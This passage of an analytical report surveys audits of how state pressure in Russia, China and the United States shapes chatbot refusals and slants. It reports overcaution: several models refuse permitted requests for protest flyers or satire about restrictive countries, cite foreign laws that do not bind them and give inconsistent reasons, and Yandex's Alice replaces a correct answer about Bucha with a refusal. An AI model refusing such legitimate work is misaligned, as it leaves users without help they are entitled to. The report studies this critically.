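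The researchers counted identical replies to find out how the models refused. Almost all of GigaChat's refusals in Russian repeated a stock message, which suggests a service filter. Most of YandexGPT's refusals in Russian varied in wording, which is more consistent with refusals learned in training.

When the Russian models did answer in English, they left out accusations of crimes less often than the American GPT-4o. The researchers looked at 47 Russian-born figures whom at least 80 percent of the models linked to a crime such as genocide or a war crime. YandexGPT left out such an accusation for 2 percent of the figures it described, GigaChat for 9 percent, and GPT-4o for 23 percent.

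### Liability and official complaints in Russia

Russia does not appear to have had a counterpart to China's filing when Noels and colleagues ran their tests, so only general duties applied. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, cites amendments to the Criminal Code from March 2022 that made public opposition to the war in Ukraine a crime, with sentences of up to 15 years. Because of these amendments, the model's developers expect the Russian text that remains online to favour the state's account, so they filter Russian web text more heavily. The law could therefore affect a Russian model through its training text as well as through its developer's fear of prosecution.

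As in China, a heavy penalty gives companies a reason to refuse broadly. The Russian image generator Kandinsky fits this explanation. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) found that it blocked 49 percent of prompts about the war, while the American generator Midjourney blocked none. Kandinsky even blocked some scenes of "liberation" by Russia, the Kremlin's own term, which a filter meant to promote the official account should have allowed.

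Some officials objected to these refusals. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, head of the presidential human rights council, complained that chatbots from Yandex and the social network VKontakte would not discuss the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk or the 2022 massacre of Ukrainian civilians in Bucha, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). Former president Dmitry Medvedev had called Yandex's chatbot a "terrible coward" for dodging other political questions. These complaints gave developers a reason to answer despite the risk of criminal prosecution, presumably in terms the officials would accept.

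Later tests of Yandex's assistant, Alice, gave different results from the Ghent study. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, published in January 2026, Ihor Samokhodskyi tested six chatbots on seven Russian claims about the war, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. When asked in Russian, Alice answered all seven questions and endorsed the Kremlin's account in six of them, but it refused to answer six when asked in English.

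This would be consistent with a move from refusal to reframing after the officials' complaints. But the Ghent team asked an earlier Yandex model about people rather than claims about the war, so the different questions may explain the change. Russia also tightened its internet censorship rules in 2025 and 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War, so it is harder to attribute a change to informal pressure. With seven questions in each language, one answer changes a rate by 14 percentage points.

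When Samokhodskyi asked in English whether the Bucha massacre was staged, Alice wrote a correct answer and then replaced it with a refusal. He calls this deliberate censorship, although his project's method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, states that the audit does not aim to prove intent or infer causality. The replacement is good evidence of a service filter, but it does not show whether a law, an official or the company's own caution led to it.

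Alice answers some questions about the war. In July 2026 Russia Matters asked five chatbots when the war began, and Alice gave the date of the full-scale invasion, 24 February 2022.

An informal check of GigaChat 3 also points to a filter outside the model. LessWrong user iva ran the model outside Sberbank's service and asked it 21 politically sensitive questions. In Russian, it refused three and gave pro-Russian answers to three. When asked equivalent questions about China in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen3 refused two and slanted 19 answers towards the Communist Party. The result needs repeating because Claude wrote the questions and analysed the answers, and because GigaChat 3 is newer than the version Noels and colleagues tested.

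Such a difference would fit the two countries' rules. A Russian company worried only about what users see could rely on a filter, but a filter alone is not enough to pass China's safety assessment.

### Ten models and laws that did not apply to them

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, tested the second prediction in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to see whether they reflect a country's laws even when a request comes from outside that country.

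The requests concerned ten places. Five of them, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, have laws against criticising the authorities and actively enforce them. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each place, the Board named a leader, an office, a governing institution and the government as a whole. It sent each of seven requests five times, in English, and received 13,524 answers. The requests went from an Australian internet address to servers mostly in the United States, with the hosting companies' optional safety filters switched off.

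Two of the seven requests, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, were for critical material. The models refused 34 percent of these requests for the restrictive countries and 14 percent for the permissive ones. The Board also counted a flattering or neutral flyer as a refusal. Its automated labels agreed with human reviewers on 97 percent of a separate sample, so labelling errors can't explain the 20-point gap.

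The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive countries | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten models | 14% | 34% |

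The gap did not extend to every political request. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether a leader had done a good job, the models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups of countries. They refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence, wherever the target was.

In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) reports that China had the highest refusal rate, 45 percent, followed by Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia. Turkey, the fifth restrictive country, came sixth, behind Taiwan. Only two of the 252 possible groups of five from the ten places would rank as high as the restrictive countries or higher. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the Board chose strongly contrasting countries, which differ in much besides their speech laws.

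### Why a refusal can match a law without the law requiring it

Gemini 3 Pro declined a request from Australia to criticise the Thai king, writing that it could not produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which ban insulting a monarch. Thailand's law did not require the model's American developer to refuse the request. Llama declined to make a flyer about Xi Jinping and mentioned that such material might be illegal in some places, including China. An auditor who did not know who built these models might take the refusals as evidence of a state-mandated constraint.

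The size of the gap also doesn't indicate whether a model is subject to a country's regulators. Claude's gap was 43 points, while the two DeepSeek models had gaps of 26 and 28, although only DeepSeek has to satisfy Chinese regulators. Liu and colleagues found that American models refused more requests set in China than in democracies. The Board found similar refusals about Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia, so American models may be reacting to repressive countries in general.

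The models' stated reasons were often inconsistent. Claude Sonnet refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi and wrote that it also could not criticise "any other political leader" in a protest context. It then produced all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles.

Concern for the user's safety explains much of the pattern. Distributing a flyer in Saudi Arabia is more dangerous than writing a limerick at home, and most models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive countries. Llama told users not to support any of the restrictive governments it gave an opinion on, but it also said there was no good reason to protest against many of them. Concern for the user's safety fits both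 answers better than sympathy for those governments does.

Taiwan is an exception to the link between refusals and a country's laws. People there can criticise the government freely, but Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 percent for the other permissive countries. Anthropic may have trained its models to be careful about disputed territories, or the models may associate Taiwan with China.

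Training text could also lead a model to associate a country with danger, for example through news reports of people imprisoned for insulting the Thai king. The 37-country audit by Waight and colleagues is of little help here because it studied friendlier answers in local languages, while the Board used only English.

**A company's legal or commercial caution** is harder to rule out. All six companies tell users not to break local laws, and training a model to enforce that rule could make it refuse to write a flyer for Bangkok. But Google's two models differed by 30 points on restrictive countries, even though the company faces the same legal risk for both. A general company policy can't explain that gap unless Google applied the policy to only one of them.

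The Board could not determine the cause. Suzor, a Board member, suggests in *An Export We Don't Want* that many of the effects could come from inadequate checks by developers rather than deliberate censorship. Whatever the cause, some models refused nothing, so a company can sell a capable model without these restrictions.

Opinions distinguish DeepSeek from the American models better than refusals do. The Board counted an answer as favourable if it approved of a leader or institution, or advised against protesting. Of the answers each model gave about China, all 60 from DeepSeek V3.2 were favourable, compared with 84 percent from R1-0528, 3 percent from Claude Sonnet and 2 percent from Grok. R1-0528 was favourable about Turkey only 2 percent of the time, so caution about restrictive countries does not fully explain its answers about China. Refusal combined with praise for one particular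 government is stronger evidence of a state-mandated constraint than refusal alone.

### Weaknesses of the Board's study

The Board argues that demonstrators in Brisbane, Australia, might get less help with material about China or Saudi Arabia. Its experiment did not test this, because the flyer request described a protest in the country concerned and did not mention Australia. A model usually has no access to a user's internet address, so it may have responded as if the user were in Bangkok or Riyadh. Adding "I live in Brisbane, and the protest is here" to half the requests would show how much of the gap comes from concern about local danger.

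Two requests are also weak evidence for a general claim about political criticism. The Board instructed every model to follow the user's instructions exactly, which may have reduced refusals, and it did not test the apps that most people use. One table in its report gives Gemini 3 Flash a refusal rate of 25 percent for Taiwan, which conflicts with the text. The rows for the Gemini and DeepSeek models seem to have been swapped, because switching them back reproduces the rates in the text.

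Meta funds the Board through an independent trust and had no role in the research, but the Board has its own interest in the subject. Nine days before the Board published the study, two of its members wrote *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), which offered its experience as a lesson for AI companies. Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described the Board as trying to extend its influence beyond Meta.

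Calvert welcomed the study as data-driven and did not dispute its method. Tang (2026) reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated Press asked several AI companies to comment but received no immediate reply. The Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect a model and to tell users when a law has influenced a refusal.

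### What different kinds of state pressure should produce

Governments can influence a model without approving it in advance, and each method gives developers different incentives:

| Kind of pressure | Answers it should produce | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Refusals on listed subjects, and official accounts where the model must answer | Many audits of Chinese models, none of which isolates the effect of approval |
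| Liability for output | Silence on a whole subject, whichever side the user takes | High refusal rates in Russian text and image models, with no comparison from before the 2022 law |
| Informal demands | A change in the direction that officials want, without a new law | Tests of Yandex products in different years, with different questions |
| Purchasing conditions | More even treatment of rival political views, perhaps only in the version sold to the government | No published test of the US rules, apparently |

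China both requires approval for models and holds developers liable for their output, so the effects of the two are hard to separate there. The clearest difference should be in how much each leads models to reframe answers instead of refusing. A Chinese developer has to limit refusals to pass the safety assessment, whereas a company that fears only prosecution can refuse as much as its customers will tolerate. GigaChat's stock refusals fit that prediction, but Alice's pro-Kremlin answers in 2026 do not, unless officials' complaints or some other pressure had made refusing risky too.

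Informal demands leave the least evidence because outsiders may never learn that an official made one. Even a public complaint, like Medvedev's, is useful to an auditor only if somebody asked the chatbot the same questions before and after it. DeepSeek's answers became stricter in 2025 after its founder met China's leaders. This may be another case of an informal demand, but the company also changed its model, which could explain the stricter answers.

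Purchasing conditions differ from laws because a company can decline the sale. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" models should not favour. That December, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put these principles into their contracts. Such conditions could work much like a legal requirement for a company that wants the business.

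The order could lead to more refusals or fewer. A supplier could satisfy the demand for neutrality by refusing to judge any politician, but the demand for truthful answers discourages refusals on matters of fact. A better test is whether a model treats rival politicians alike. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* found that GPT-4.1's refusals centred on American political figures, with Joe Biden first, followed by Trump and Kamala Harris. That monitoring ended before the guidance came out, so auditors could repeat it with current models to see whether the differences have narrowed. They would miss any change that a company made only to the version it sells to the government.

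In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for public comment on a proposed policy statement that would go beyond government purchases. It concerns companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert notes that all but one of the commission's examples are hypothetical. The proposal's emphasis on secrecy suggests that a company might comply by disclosing a slant instead of removing it. An audit of the model's answers would then find no change.
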